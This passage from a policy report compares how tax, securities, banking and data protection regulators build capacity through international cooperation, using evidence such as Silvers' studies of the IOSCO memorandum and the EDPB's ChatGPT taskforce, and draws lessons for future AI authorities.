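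Norway's own programme gives an idea of the full cost. It spent NOK 98.7 million (roughly $10 million) from 2018 to 2023, according to *Evaluation of the Norwegian Tax Administration’s Capacity Building Program* (Fugelsnes, Engen and Tomaškovičová, 2025), a review by the consultancy KPMG. In that period it set up three long-term partnerships and gave shorter help to four other administrations. This one donor's programme cost nearly half as much as the ratio implies for all 165, though the comparison is rough because the Norwegian work covered computer systems and call centres as well as audits. In the first quarter of 2020, staff time cost the Norwegians NOK 5.1 million and travel NOK 1.1 million, so a budget that covered flights but not salaries would have missed most of the expense.

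### What the auditors would have collected anyway

The secretariat compiles the revenue figures, and its platform collects reports from host administrations and experts. The figures cover 2012 to 2025, including pilot work in Colombia and Kenya before the formal launch. Goulder explains that the programme publishes results by region to keep governments anonymous. As a result, outsiders cannot compare a claimed gain with a country's own accounts or tell whether one very large settlement accounts for much of a region's total.

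Attributing a result to the programme requires showing that the result would not have happened otherwise. OECD/UNDP's chapter on measuring impact describes no baseline or comparison group, and it appears to credit the programme and its partners with the additional tax that hosts report from assisted work. The return is the tax collected on assisted cases beyond what the same office would have collected on them alone, divided by the full cost. The headline figure in effect assumes that the office would have collected nothing on those cases without help.

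Tax offices would probably have collected some of the revenue without the foreign experts. James Karanja, who then headed the secretariat, told Goulder that experts take the cases with the highest risk to revenue, although some hosts start with smaller ones. A competent office would have audited many of the biggest cases anyway.

Even so, the programme could be worth its money if *R₀* is very large. At the stated cost, governments break even if 0.8% of the revenue is additional. If the real cost were five times as high, they would need 4% to break even, and 10% would still return 2.5 to 1. A large ratio isn't absurd, because early audits in a country that has hardly examined multinationals may well pay unusually high returns.

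None of this shows that anyone learned, because an expert who did the whole audit himself while the local staff watched would produce the same revenue. To test for learning, an evaluator would need to see how the local auditors handle other cases after the expert has gone.

A proper comparison is possible but difficult. An administration could choose 40 suitable cases and assign the expert to 20 at random. But if the auditors learned from him, they would use the skill on the other 20 as well, so the better the teaching worked, the smaller the measured difference would be. Randomising between regional offices would reduce that problem. Another option is to stagger the start of help across countries and compare those already receiving it with those still waiting. The initiative planned to start 30 programmes in 2025 and started 13, so some administrations do wait, although the delays were hardly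 random. A cheaper test would give auditors an old anonymised file before and after the programme and have someone mark the answers without knowing which came first.

AI authorities would find this harder still, because they don't collect a tax. Fines are a poor substitute for tax revenue as a measure, since good supervision might lead to fewer of them. But testing inspectors on old files would work just as well for those who read a company's account of how it tested its model.

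### Whose revenue is it in Africa?

The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), an association of 44 countries, publishes similar figures. ATAF (2026) reports that the audits it supported in 2025 led to $907.8 million in assessments, of which governments collected $685.8 million. It gave technical assistance to 35 countries and trained 2,433 officials. In an earlier notice, ATAF (2026) wrote that its support had "generated" the money, which is a strong causal claim.

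This figure should not be added to the $2.2 billion that Tax Inspectors Without Borders reports for Africa, because an audit in a joint programme can appear in both counts. The two organisations run the African programmes together, and a note to OECD/UNDP's revenue chart attributes all the reported figures to collective work with partners, including ATAF. ATAF's executive secretary, Mary Baine, says her organisation's collaboration contributed to the same $2.2 billion.

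The overlap is probably partial. Christopher's *ATAF Records $907.8m in Tax Assessments in 2025* lists $47.1 million from transfer pricing audits, $143 million from value added tax (VAT) on cross-border sales and $3.6 million from taxes on digital services. The transfer pricing money is the most likely to appear twice, since transfer pricing is the core of the joint programmes. The VAT money probably doesn't, because Tax Inspectors Without Borders had not yet started any programmes on VAT in digital trade. But these three items total less than $200 million, and nobody can calculate the overlap without a breakdown of the rest.

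ATAF's collections also rose by more than 350% in a year, largely through VAT measures, according to *African Tax Forum Helped Raise $686M In 2025, Report Says* (Pinner, 2026). Auditors' skills rarely improve that fast. More likely, a country changed its rules or began to enforce them against foreign sellers, who then paid without a long dispute. That would also help explain why governments collected 76% of what ATAF's audits assessed, against 40% for the African programmes of Tax Inspectors Without Borders. Helping a government tax online sales from abroad is valuable, but the increase in collections is weak evidence that its auditors have become better at their work.

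### Seven years of Norwegian help

Since 2018 the Norwegian Tax Administration has sent its ordinary staff to work with counterparts abroad, and its long-term partners are now Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Zanzibar. The partners value the help, and told the outside evaluators, Fugelsnes and colleagues, that the Norwegians understood their difficulties because they were tax officials too, and were willing to adapt plans when circumstances changed. Zanzibar's hotel audits became digital, more frequent and better, and Rwanda wrote new guidance for auditing five industries, including banking and mining.

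The evaluators nonetheless concluded that after seven years and NOK 100 million "it is not clear what has been achieved". Annual reports mostly described activities, and their main figure was the number of trips staff had made. The programme aimed to raise tax revenue as a share of the economy, but that measure appeared in its reports only once, for Zanzibar in 2024. Norad, which funds the programme, had asked for better reporting from the start.

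Revenue figures would not have settled the question anyway. Zanzibar's tax revenue rose from 9% to 12% of the economy over five years while Rwanda's stayed at around 14%, though both had engaged managers and Norwegian help. An effect of that help would be easiest to identify in Zanzibar, the only partner with no other foreign support at the time of the evaluation. In Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, several donors help the same administration, so each could claim credit for the same improvement. But tax revenue as a share of the economy also changes with new laws and economic conditions. Zanzibar depends on tourism, so the pandemic makes it difficult to compare its figures across those years.

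When asked directly, about 40% of the 59 Norwegian experts who answered thought their counterparts' capacity had improved to a large or very large extent, 35% saw limited or moderate improvement, and around a fifth didn't know. People tend to think well of their own teaching, so I would treat the 40% as an upper guess. The survey of partner administrations had six respondents.

Part of the problem was staffing. The programme drew on more than 100 experts, who each gave it a little time alongside a full-time job in Norway. A new expert typically needed one or two trips to understand a partner's problems, even after years of preparatory missions, and any replacement had to start again. Such brief involvement leaves little time to pass on tacit knowledge. Fugelsnes and colleagues recommend a smaller, more committed group. They also suggest longer postings for the resident advisers in partner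 offices, because advisers tend to spend their first year getting to know the place.

They also question whether tax officials are the right teachers for everything. Norwegians who advised on network infrastructure or call-centre etiquette had no special knowledge of how those things work in a tax office, and a local firm could probably have taught these subjects for less. Peers have an advantage in teaching work that only a tax administration does, such as audits.

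The evaluators think it is too early to judge long-term effects. The first partnership agreements date from 2022, and the preparatory years, which the pandemic disrupted, used 40% of the money. Weak records also don't prove that the programme achieved little. If it had counted revenue the way Tax Inspectors Without Borders does, it might have looked far better without having taught anyone more.

### A comparison group in Tanzania

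The best evidence on causation comes from Tanzania, where the Finnish Tax Administration has worked with the national revenue authority since 2018, with a budget of €2.7 million up to 2026. An external evaluation judged the project successful and innovative, according to the summary published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Project evaluation of the Technical Assistance to Tanzania Revenue Authority*. It credits the peer-to-peer model and says the Tanzanian side's strong commitment made it more effective.

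One part of the project had a comparison group. The two administrations developed a method for choosing which companies to audit based on the risk that they had underpaid, and tried it first in the Dar es Salaam region. *The effects of a risk-based approach to tax examinations* compares the change there with the change elsewhere in the country (a difference-in-differences design). The estimated effect was an increase of about 15% in adjusted taxable income, the income that auditors establish, during the first year.

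This claim is much smaller than 125 to 1 and much better supported. It depends on the assumption that Dar es Salaam would otherwise have followed the same path as the other regions, which is open to some doubt because the city is the country's commercial centre. The outcome is taxable income after the auditors' corrections, so it is closer to tax assessed than to tax collected. The result covers one year, so it is unclear whether the gain lasted.

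The study also can't separate the effect of learning from that of the new tool. The journal version of *The effects of a risk-based approach to tax examinations* describes how the pilot combined the selection method with staff training and changes in management. Auditors who are no better than before will still find more unpaid tax if they are sent to the right companies. If better targeting accounts for most of the 15%, a shared method for picking cases can help other regulators quickly, perhaps before anyone's judgement improves. For an AI authority with a handful of inspectors and thousands of systems to watch, such a method might be the first thing worth borrowing.

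### When trained auditors leave

African officials told Christensen that they recruited and trained bright people, "and then they go and join the enemy". Auditors who understand transfer pricing are worth far more to the companies they audit, and to those companies' advisers, than a government usually pays. Twenty years later, Fugelsnes and colleagues found that the private sector still regularly poaches officials trained through development programmes, and that low public salaries make this easier.

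The Norwegian experts saw staff turnover as a relatively large threat to lasting results, but the partner administrations worried less about it. Rwanda and Zanzibar both acknowledged a general turnover problem but were wary of saying that it undermined the help they had received. Both sides have reasons to slant their answers, since hosts want the support to continue and experts may prefer to blame departures for disappointing results. The Norwegian programme didn't list turnover among its risks, and OECD/UNDP give no figure for how many trained auditors are still in their posts.

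Even moderate staff losses add up. If 15% of a trained group left each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, 44% would remain after five years, or about five of the 12 auditors who took part in Seychelles. A large administration could absorb such losses, but a small one might lose the skill altogether if two particular people resigned.

An auditor who leaves for the private sector takes her skill with her. She may help her new employer defend aggressive prices, or persuade it to drop them because she knows what her former colleagues will look for. Her move can also influence the regulator she left, if the remaining staff hope for similar jobs.

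Hosts can partly protect themselves against losing trained staff by spreading what an expert teaches. Georgia's manual and courses will remain after the people who wrote them leave, although they convey less than an experienced colleague would. In Azerbaijan, trained auditors teach newcomers, which preserves more of the expertise if enough of those auditors stay. Tax Inspectors Without Borders also plans to begin exchanges between administrations in poorer countries in 2026, and expects the professional development they provide to help keep staff. That could work for people who value interesting assignments, but the assignments also make them more attractive to companies.

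## What have financial supervisors gained from their networks?

Financial supervisors have dealt with each other directly for half a century. Economists have tested some of the results against comparison groups, which most of the tax programmes lack. Much of the cooperation happens through three bodies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bankers set up in 1974, writes standards for banks. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of stock and bond markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors does the same for insurance.

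Two other bodies focus on training. In 1998 the Basel Committee and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, created the Financial Stability Institute to run courses for supervisors. The Toronto Centre, a non-profit founded the same year, mainly trains supervisors from poorer countries. The best measurements of what supervisors gain come from studies of an agreement in which securities regulators promise to help with each other's investigations.

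### How a regulator joins the IOSCO memorandum

Suppose somebody buys shares in a New York company the day before a takeover, through an account at a foreign bank. The SEC can see the trade, but only the bank knows whose account it is, so the SEC needs the local regulator's help. In the 1980s and 1990s it often got none. Some regulators had no power to demand bank records, and secrecy laws stopped others from passing them on. A US court could send a formal request through diplomatic channels, but that might take years, and by then the buyer could have moved the money. Pairs of regulators also signed memoranda, but in the early ones both sides routinely admitted that they lacked the authority to share information.

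After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted to cut off money for terrorism, and their support allowed regulators to go further. In 2002 IOSCO introduced its Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, a single non-binding agreement open to all its members. Before a regulator can sign, other regulators check that it is able to meet its commitments.

IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the test for applicants, who answer nine questions and attach the relevant laws. An applicant has to show that it can obtain the records needed to reconstruct a trade, including bank and brokerage records, and find out who really controls an account or a company. It must be able to take statements, at least from people who agree to give them. It must also be able to send all this information abroad, keep what it receives confidential, and help even if nobody broke the law in its own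 country.

A team of regulators from other countries reads the answers, asks for clarification and writes a draft report, which the applicant can comment on. A larger screening group then makes a recommendation, and three committee chairs decide. The median applicant has taken about 14 months from application to signature. IOSCO warns applicants that the reviewers are not experts in their legislation. Nearly all the questions concern legal authority, so the procedure tests a regulator's legal powers better than its staff's abilities.

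An applicant that lacks some of the powers can join a second list, for members that have promised to seek them. By then the reviewers have told it which provisions prevent full membership, and it can take that finding to its parliament. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight* reported in 2010 that South Korea and Uruguay had moved from the second list to full membership after changing their laws. At that point 67 regulators had signed, and 43 others still faced legal obstacles.

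IOSCO also put pressure on members to sign the memorandum. In 2005 it gave them five years to sign or risk losing their voting rights, and the IMF takes membership into account when it assesses a country's financial system. Some countries added their own pressure. India requires foreigners who buy Indian shares to live in a country that has signed the memorandum or has a separate agreement with India's regulator, according to Markets Media's *Iosco tightens cross border cooperation*. The memorandum has 131 signatories, according to IOSCO's work programme for 2026, and Mondo Visione reported that Belize joined in May.

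IOSCO thus gave many legislatures a reason to grant new powers, which is the clearest gain in oversight capacity from financial supervisors' networks. It is less clear how many laws IOSCO led to, because some signatories already had the powers and others might have passed the laws anyway to fight money laundering.

IOSCO has had less success with a more demanding version. The enhanced memorandum of 2017 lets signatories obtain auditors' working papers and telephone records for each other and compel people to attend interviews, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* (a page from Hong Kong's regulator). Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The original had 67 signatories at the same age of eight years. Legislatures are presumably slower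 to approve more intrusive powers, but the comparison also suggests that the deadline and the threat to voting rights were a large part of why regulators signed the original.

### What changed after countries joined

Regulators use the agreement heavily, with 3,330 requests for help in 2016 and 4,803 in 2017. The SEC accounted for only about an eighth of the 2017 total. These counts don't show whether the answers were useful, so the effect on enforcement needs a separate test.

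Roger Silvers, an accounting researcher at the University of Utah, has done most of this testing. He enclosed two of his studies in *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (2021), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies. One of them, *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (2020), covers 1,652 foreign companies from 59 countries with shares listed in the United States between 1995 and 2010. Countries applied to join the memorandum at different times, so Silvers could compare companies whose home regulator had applied with those whose regulator had not. The SEC took action in 1.92% of company-years (one company observed for one year) when the home regulator had applied, compared with 0.63% when it had not. Nearly three-quarters of the cases concerned financial reporting or insider trading.

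That threefold difference probably overstates the effect, because the SEC was becoming stricter with everyone. A 2002 US law had tightened the rules after the Enron scandal, and the agency's budget had grown. Silvers controlled for company size, past private lawsuits and other predictors of trouble, and found that the odds of an SEC case were 2.79 times as high after an application. When he also controlled for differences between countries and years, the ratio fell to 2.18.

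In his simplest model with those same allowances, the increase is 0.84 percentage points. Over the 6,300 company-years after an application, that comes to about 53 extra cases out of the 121 the SEC brought. That isn't many for eight years, though the threat of a case may deter far more misconduct than the SEC punishes.

The estimate would still be misleading if countries tended to join just as their companies were getting into trouble. Silvers thinks this is unlikely because the push to join came from governments worried about terrorism, and the date of admission depended on obscure secrecy laws and on how busy the reviewers were. The increase also matched the real admission dates better than the false dates he tested, and it barely changed when he left out British and Canadian companies, the two largest groups. He lists the SEC as one of his affiliations, but he collected the cases from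 public records.

To measure effects outside the United States, Silvers looked at bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear a customer knows something they don't, so less insider trading should narrow it. He used about 1.1 million quarterly observations from around the world between 2000 and mid-2014, and compared shares listed outside a company's home country with purely domestic shares in the same market. Once the memorandum linked the two countries' regulators, spreads on the foreign-listed shares narrowed by 25% to 35%, depending on the model, and spreads on the same companies' shares at home narrowed by 6% to 9%.

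The pattern across countries fits the idea that spreads narrowed because regulators had better access to evidence. Some countries have blocking statutes, which make it a crime to hand information to foreign authorities, and IOSCO requires members to create exceptions to them. Spreads narrowed by about 41% where the company's home country had such a statute and the country of the foreign listing did not. However, spreads began to narrow about nine months before the link took effect. Silvers attributes this to traders anticipating the new laws, which is plausible given how long admission takes.

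The evidence on investment is more mixed. In *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*, Silvers (2021) estimated that when two countries became linked, their holdings of each other's shares rose by 11% relative to similar pairs without a link. He puts the increase at roughly $1.8 trillion, but the true sum is probably smaller because he applied the 11% to all cross-border shareholdings, including those between countries that were never linked. *Institutional mobility in global capital markets* (2024) reports that cross-border mergers also rise with cooperation.

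*Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020), which Silvers co-wrote, studied investment funds and found a $110 billion relative increase in foreign investment in companies with a US listing. But the funds were moving money out of other companies in the same countries, and the study found no net change in investment between countries. Silvers argues that its design was poorly suited to detecting such a change, because it could not fully control for economic conditions in the country receiving the money. The effect on enforcement doesn't depend on whether Silvers is right.

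### Access or skill?

Silvers describes three ways cooperation could help investors: regulators can catch more wrongdoers, make better decisions by drawing on each other's experience, or spare companies duplicate paperwork. Only better decisions would clearly count as learning, and he does not try to separate the three effects.

About 78% of the increase in investment came in the same year that two regulators became linked. This suggests that the gains came from better access to evidence rather than from learning. A new legal channel can give an investigator a bank record within weeks, but investigators usually take years to get better at their work. The timing isn't conclusive, since investors might have reacted in advance to improvements they expected later.

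Silvers's main method for studying spreads compares shares within one market in the same quarter, so it cancels out anything that improves supervision of the whole market, including better inspectors. Learning would be most visible in those market-wide improvements. When he drops this restriction, spreads on all shares in a country appear to have narrowed by 7% to 13% after its regulator joined. Some of that may be learning, but it may also come from new laws, bigger budgets or other reforms at the same time, and Silvers considers the figure less reliable than his main results.

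IOSCO gives its members chances to learn. According to its annual report for 2024, members of its enforcement committee discuss cross-border cases and share investigation techniques. The committee also runs conferences on technology in enforcement. The report's evidence that people learned from them is feedback from participants, who found the content informative and the networking valuable. This feedback doesn't measure skill, and neither do IOSCO's formal reviews. A 2025 review of 55 jurisdictions found that most had processes for spotting risks to the whole financial system and for deciding which activities to regulate, but some emerging markets had not settled who was responsible or how their own regulators should share information.

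IOSCO could get much closer to measuring skill with information its members already hold. Every request under the memorandum has a date and an answer, and the regulator that made the request knows whether the answer helped. If newer members' answers became faster and more complete over their first five years, while the requests stayed about as difficult, that would be decent evidence that their staff were learning. Regulators may be reluctant to grade each other in public, but they could publish the results without naming countries.

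### Supervisory colleges and the failure of Fortis

Bank supervisors have a different arrangement, the supervisory college, which brings together the supervisors responsible for one cross-border bank or insurer in the countries where it operates. The home supervisor, from the country where the parent company is based, chairs the college and invites the host supervisors, who oversee subsidiaries and branches elsewhere. Each member reports what it has found in its own part of the company. The members then try to agree on the main risks to the group and on who will examine what.

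A supervisory college is in principle an excellent setting for passing on tacit knowledge, because its members supervise the same bank year after year. A host supervisor who sees only a local subsidiary can watch how the home supervisor questions the bank's top management. She may also learn that a risk model she has struggled to understand came from headquarters, and that a colleague found a fault in it last year.

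The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years on Fortis, a large Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, but their good working relationship did not save it in the 2008 crisis. On 28 September the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to put €11.2 billion into the group. The joint rescue collapsed within days. On 3 October the Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and Belgium took over most of what remained of the bank and arranged to sell a majority stake to BNP Paribas. The two countries' authorities had disagreed about how urgent the bank's problems were, and each government was spending its own taxpayers' money and answering to its own voters. More training would hardly have changed that. The episode supports Verdier's argument that regulators answer to people at home.

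After the crisis, G20 leaders called for supervisory colleges for all major cross-border banks. The Basel Committee published principles for running them in 2010 and revised them in 2014. According to the committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), its 2015 review found that home and host supervisors had problems sharing information, assessing risks together and preparing for a crisis. The committee reported progress on all three, but said that legal limits on sharing information remained, along with a shortage of supervisory resources and "expectation gaps" between home and host supervisors.

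Home and host supervisors can expect different things from a supervisory college. A subsidiary may hold 1% of a bank's assets and still be the second-largest lender in a small country. The host supervisor there wants to know everything about the parent, while the home supervisor has 30 other hosts to deal with and little reason to spend time on this one. Limited resources make this worse. The Basel Committee found that colleges had made progress, but its members also run many of the colleges they were reviewing, so the finding is weaker evidence than an outside assessment would be.

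Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, provide such an outside test. They collected agreements between bank supervisors in 93 countries and asked whether banks became safer when the supervisors of their home and host countries cooperated. A common measure of safety in this field is the Z-score:

*Z = (profit as a share of assets + capital as a share of assets) / usual variation in profit as a share of assets*

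A bank with a profit of 1% and capital of 7%, whose profit usually varies by 0.8 percentage points (the standard deviation), has a Z-score of 10. Its profit would have to fall by ten times that variation before losses wiped out its capital.

Beck and colleagues found that cooperation is associated with more stable banks, particularly among the smaller international ones. An overview of the research by Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes the benefit as limited to relatively small cross-border banks. That is disappointing, since the failure of a very large bank does the most damage. Very large banks may not benefit because a bank with subsidiaries in 40 countries can respond to closer supervision in some of them by moving its risks to others. Large AI developers might find it even easier to move, because they don't need a branch with customers to train a model or run a test.

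Supervisors didn't choose their partners at random, so part of the link may reflect other ties between their countries. The study also covers agreements to cooperate, not what happened in meetings, so it can't show whether supervisors became more skilful or only received information they couldn't get before.

### What supervisors teach each other about AI

Financial supervisors have a head start in overseeing AI because many of them have inspected the statistical models that banks use for lending and trading. They have to apply that experience to systems that are much harder to explain and often come from outside the firm.

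Most of their shared work so far is written guidance. IOSCO set up a working group on AI, which first published a report on how firms in securities markets use AI and what could go wrong. The insurance supervisors' association published a paper on supervising AI in July 2025, and the Financial Stability Board followed in October with a report on how authorities can monitor the spread of AI through finance.

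In May 2026 IOSCO added a toolkit for supervisors. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), it covers how firms govern AI and manage its risks, what they buy from outside suppliers, what they disclose, and what records and reports they keep. It gives examples of questions to ask firms, indicators for tracking the use of AI, and ways of gathering information, such as surveys and on-site inspections.

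A regulator in a small market can use such a list right away, and it probably saves her weeks. But she also needs to judge the answers. Suppose a broker tells her that its staff check the chatbot's advice to customers by reviewing a sample every month. A supervisor who has examined several chatbots would want to know how the broker chose the sample, whether reviewers saw the customer's whole conversation, and what happened after the supplier last changed the model.

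Some of the exchange concerns regulators' own use of AI. IOSCO's enforcement committee discussed in 2024 how members can use it in their cases, and its conference that April covered generative AI and the use of machine learning to find fraud and insider trading. Under the 2026 work programme, members are also due to share their knowledge of AI tools for supervision. Using AI and overseeing firms' use of it are different skills, but they overlap. An official who has built a program to flag suspicious trades and seen it flag hundreds of innocent ones has a better idea of what to ask a bank about its own program.

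IOSCO has published much less about whether any of this works. It could test inspectors on an anonymised file before and after training, a method that would also suit tax auditors, and train half the agencies first so that the others serve as a comparison group.

Better inspectors would still have trouble getting access, because many financial firms will use models from developers in other countries. Banks' contracts with foreign suppliers often give the bank and its supervisor the right to audit the supplier. In his letter to the Financial Stability Board, Silvers expected such clauses to be useless in practice when the laws of two countries conflict. He suggested building on the IOSCO memorandum, but noted that in many countries the bank supervisor is separate from the securities regulator and so may not be able to use it. The memorandum is also meant for investigating violations of securities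 law, and a request to examine how a developer tested its model might not involve one.

Silvers suggests instead that each country list the places whose supervisors are competent and willing to cooperate, and let banks use important suppliers only if those suppliers operate and store their data there. This would be quicker to set up than a worldwide agreement. He also points out that any network of this kind has a weakness, because as more countries join, the few that stay out become more attractive to companies that want to avoid supervision.

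## What have data protection authorities gained from working together?

Data protection authorities in the EU all enforce the GDPR, and when they disagree about a company, they can settle the matter by a vote that binds the authority in charge. The IOSCO memorandum lets securities regulators ask foreign counterparts for help, but it doesn't let them change each other's decisions. Data protection authorities were also among the first regulators to deal with generative AI, because ChatGPT was already answering questions about real people more than two years before the first rules of the EU's AI Act applied.

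### From a yearly conference to a binding vote

The loosest arrangement is the Global Privacy Assembly, a yearly conference that began in 1979 and has more than 130 member authorities. Its members pass non-binding resolutions, including one on generative AI in 2023. Officials who attend probably gain contacts more than skills.

The Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) began in 2010 and has organised sweeps since 2013, according to BABL AI's *Global Privacy Regulators Launch 2025 Sweep Targeting Children's Data Protection*. In a sweep, data protection authorities in many countries check websites or apps against the same list of points during the same week. The 2025 sweep looked at services that children use. The Canadian, British and Guernsey authorities coordinated it and wrote the report on its results (GPEN, 2026).

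Staff from 27 authorities took part in a joint review of children's websites and apps between 3 and 7 November 2025, according to *2025 global privacy sweep examined websites and apps used by children* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. They used the services as a child would, trying to find privacy information, choose settings and delete an account. Marketing-Interactive's *Children's privacy at greater risk as apps collect more personal data* puts the total at 876 websites and apps, or about 32 per authority. Because the review repeated an exercise from 2015, the authorities could compare the results and report that more of these services collect personal data than a decade ago and that safeguards are still inconsistent.

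A sweep suits new authorities because it requires no legal powers or exchange of confidential files and comes with a ready-made method. AI authorities could use one to check whether chatbots disclose that they are machines. But sweepers see only what a user sees, so they can't tell what a company does with the data afterwards. The results also describe the apps, not the people who checked them. GPEN could learn something about its members by giving two authorities the same 20 apps and comparing their verdicts.

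In June 2024, the British and Canadian privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation into 23andMe, a genetic testing company that had lost customers' data to hackers. A year later the British authority fined the company £2.31 million. The Canadian commissioner also found violations but had no power to fine it.

Such cases are rare partly because of legal obstacles. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's authorities, commissioned an outside expert, Helena Kastlova, to study these obstacles. The EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026) summarises her findings, which draw on answers from 18 authorities in Europe and in countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. Many can't share personal or confidential information, use their investigative powers on behalf of a foreign authority, or enforce a decision abroad.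 Securities regulators had much the same problems before the IOSCO memorandum.

Even in the EU, where the GDPR provides for joint operations, authorities had started only five by late 2023 (EDPB, 2023). Most of those that had never tried one saw no need for it, and three cited a lack of resources. Austria had no national provision for visiting investigators. Three authorities that had worked together on a major case called the experience very positive, both legally and technically. Another found the procedure impractical because of language and the effort of agreeing on protocols.

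Authorities much prefer to ask each other for help informally. By November 2023 they had made 12,313 voluntary requests for assistance and only 971 formal ones, which carry a one-month deadline. They generally answered the voluntary requests just as fast. Many were probably routine, such as passing on a complaint, but authorities also used them to discuss legal questions from live cases.

The strongest form of cooperation is the one-stop shop. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB makes a decision that the lead authority must follow. The EDPB had made 11 such binding decisions by December 2023. Ireland's authority, which leads cases involving many large American technology companies, challenged three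 of them in court, arguing that the EDPB had no right to order it to investigate further. It lost in January 2025.

The EDPB made no binding decisions in 2025. Its annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026), presents this as progress in building consensus. That may be right, since members now have years of earlier decisions to guide them. But the lack of binding decisions is equally consistent with authorities objecting less often because objections take so much work.

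### Experts, tools and exchanges

The EDPB also tries to make its members more capable. In its coordinated enforcement actions, authorities choose one topic a year and investigate it in parallel. In 2025 they looked at whether organisations delete personal data when people ask them to. Thirty-two authorities took part, more than there are member states because Germany has several, and 764 organisations responded. The report lists recurring problems, makes non-binding recommendations, and collects the guidance and templates that countries already had, so an authority without a template can borrow one. Twenty-five authorities joined the 2026 round, on whether organisations tell people how their data is used, according to Digital Watch's *EU watchdogs launch GDPR transparency sweep*. These actions let an authority compare its results with its neighbours', but its staff don't necessarily see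 colleagues from other authorities at work.

A second tool, the Support Pool of Experts, pays outside specialists to write studies or build software that several authorities need. It aims to run about ten projects a year, according to EFDPO's *Support the EDPB's work as an expert*. By the end of 2025, the EDPB had launched 30 projects in four years and finished 25. One of the most practical is a program that audits websites for compliance while the inspector visits them. It is free and open source, and since 2025 colleagues have been able to share audits through a server. Adapting it should cost little, because websites work the same way across countries.

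The Croatian authority asked for a guide to the privacy risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, after a growing number of organisations sent it questions. Isabel Barberà, an outside expert, wrote the guide in about seven months. It includes three worked examples: a customer service chatbot, a system that monitors students' progress and a travel assistant. The guide mainly helps organisations assess their own systems, which could spare authorities some enforcement work.

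The pool has 635 approved experts, of whom 71% are lawyers, 25% have technical expertise and 4% have both. About 180 people with technical skills are plenty for eight or so projects a year, so a shortage of experts is probably not why authorities complain of lacking technical knowledge. Only nine authorities have ever proposed a project. To propose one, an authority has to know what it needs and spare somebody to supervise the work, and the least capable authorities may be unable to do either. The experts are also not regulators, and an authority loses their skills when the contract ends unless its staff have worked closely with them.

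The EDPB's bootcamps come closer to peer learning. About 50 officials from 24 authorities attended the third, a two-day event in Brussels in October 2025 on AI and how to audit it. An official from the Dutch authority ran a hands-on workshop on building algorithms, and French colleagues described audits they had done before and after AI systems went into use. At least 30 participants had never attended an EDPB event, and at least 16 had attended the first bootcamp. The EDPB calls the event a success, but it hasn't reported what participants did differently once back at their own authorities.

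Staff exchanges could teach more because they last longer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, runs an exchange programme with the EDPB. Under the rules in EDPS (2024), staff can apply every two years to work for between two weeks and six months at another authority, at the EDPS or in the EDPB's secretariat. A panel matches applicants with hosts, and those it accepts first get two days of training in Brussels. Afterwards, visitors and hosts can fill in a satisfaction survey, which is used in a closing report for the EDPB's members. Two weeks is enough to see how another office runs an investigation, but hardly enough to take part in one. A better test than the survey would be to ask a visitor's own manager a year later which of the visitor's methods had changed.

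### ChatGPT, from Rome to Dublin

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The company had no recognised EU establishment at the time, so it had no lead authority and each national authority could act on its own. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media. Later that month the EDPB set up a taskforce so that national authorities could share information.

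Several data protection authorities had opened their own investigations into ChatGPT, according to EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The taskforce drew up a common set of questions for OpenAI, which a small authority could use instead of writing its own. The taskforce couldn't make decisions itself, and the preliminary views in its May 2024 report didn't bind the national investigations. On false statements about people, the taskforce thought OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong were useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", in a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

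By then the Irish authority had become the lead authority for ChatGPT, because on 15 February 2024 it had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

In September 2024 Ireland asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, and its members adopted one in December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from it or obtain it by asking the model questions. A company may rely on its "legitimate interest" to train a model without people's consent, but only if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary for it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. If a company trained its model illegally, later uses of the model can also be illegal, unless the model is anonymous.

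The opinion gave every authority the same list of things to examine, including how well a model resists attempts to extract its training data. Each authority still decides case by case. An inspector can learn the three steps from the text, but she needs a tester to judge whether an attacker could extract personal data from a model. The opinion therefore helps authorities with technical staff much more than those without.

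National authorities have since acted in different ways. In January 2025 the Garante restricted two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot from processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026). In June the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. In May the Irish authority let Meta train AI on Europeans' public posts after the company made changes. The Hamburg authority began preparing an urgent order to stop this in Germany, but dropped the plan after a Cologne court refused a consumer group's request for an injunction. The EDPB also widened the taskforce's remit to all generative AI in 2025. The taskforce now mainly covers companies with no establishment in Europe, where there is no lead authority and coordination is most needed.

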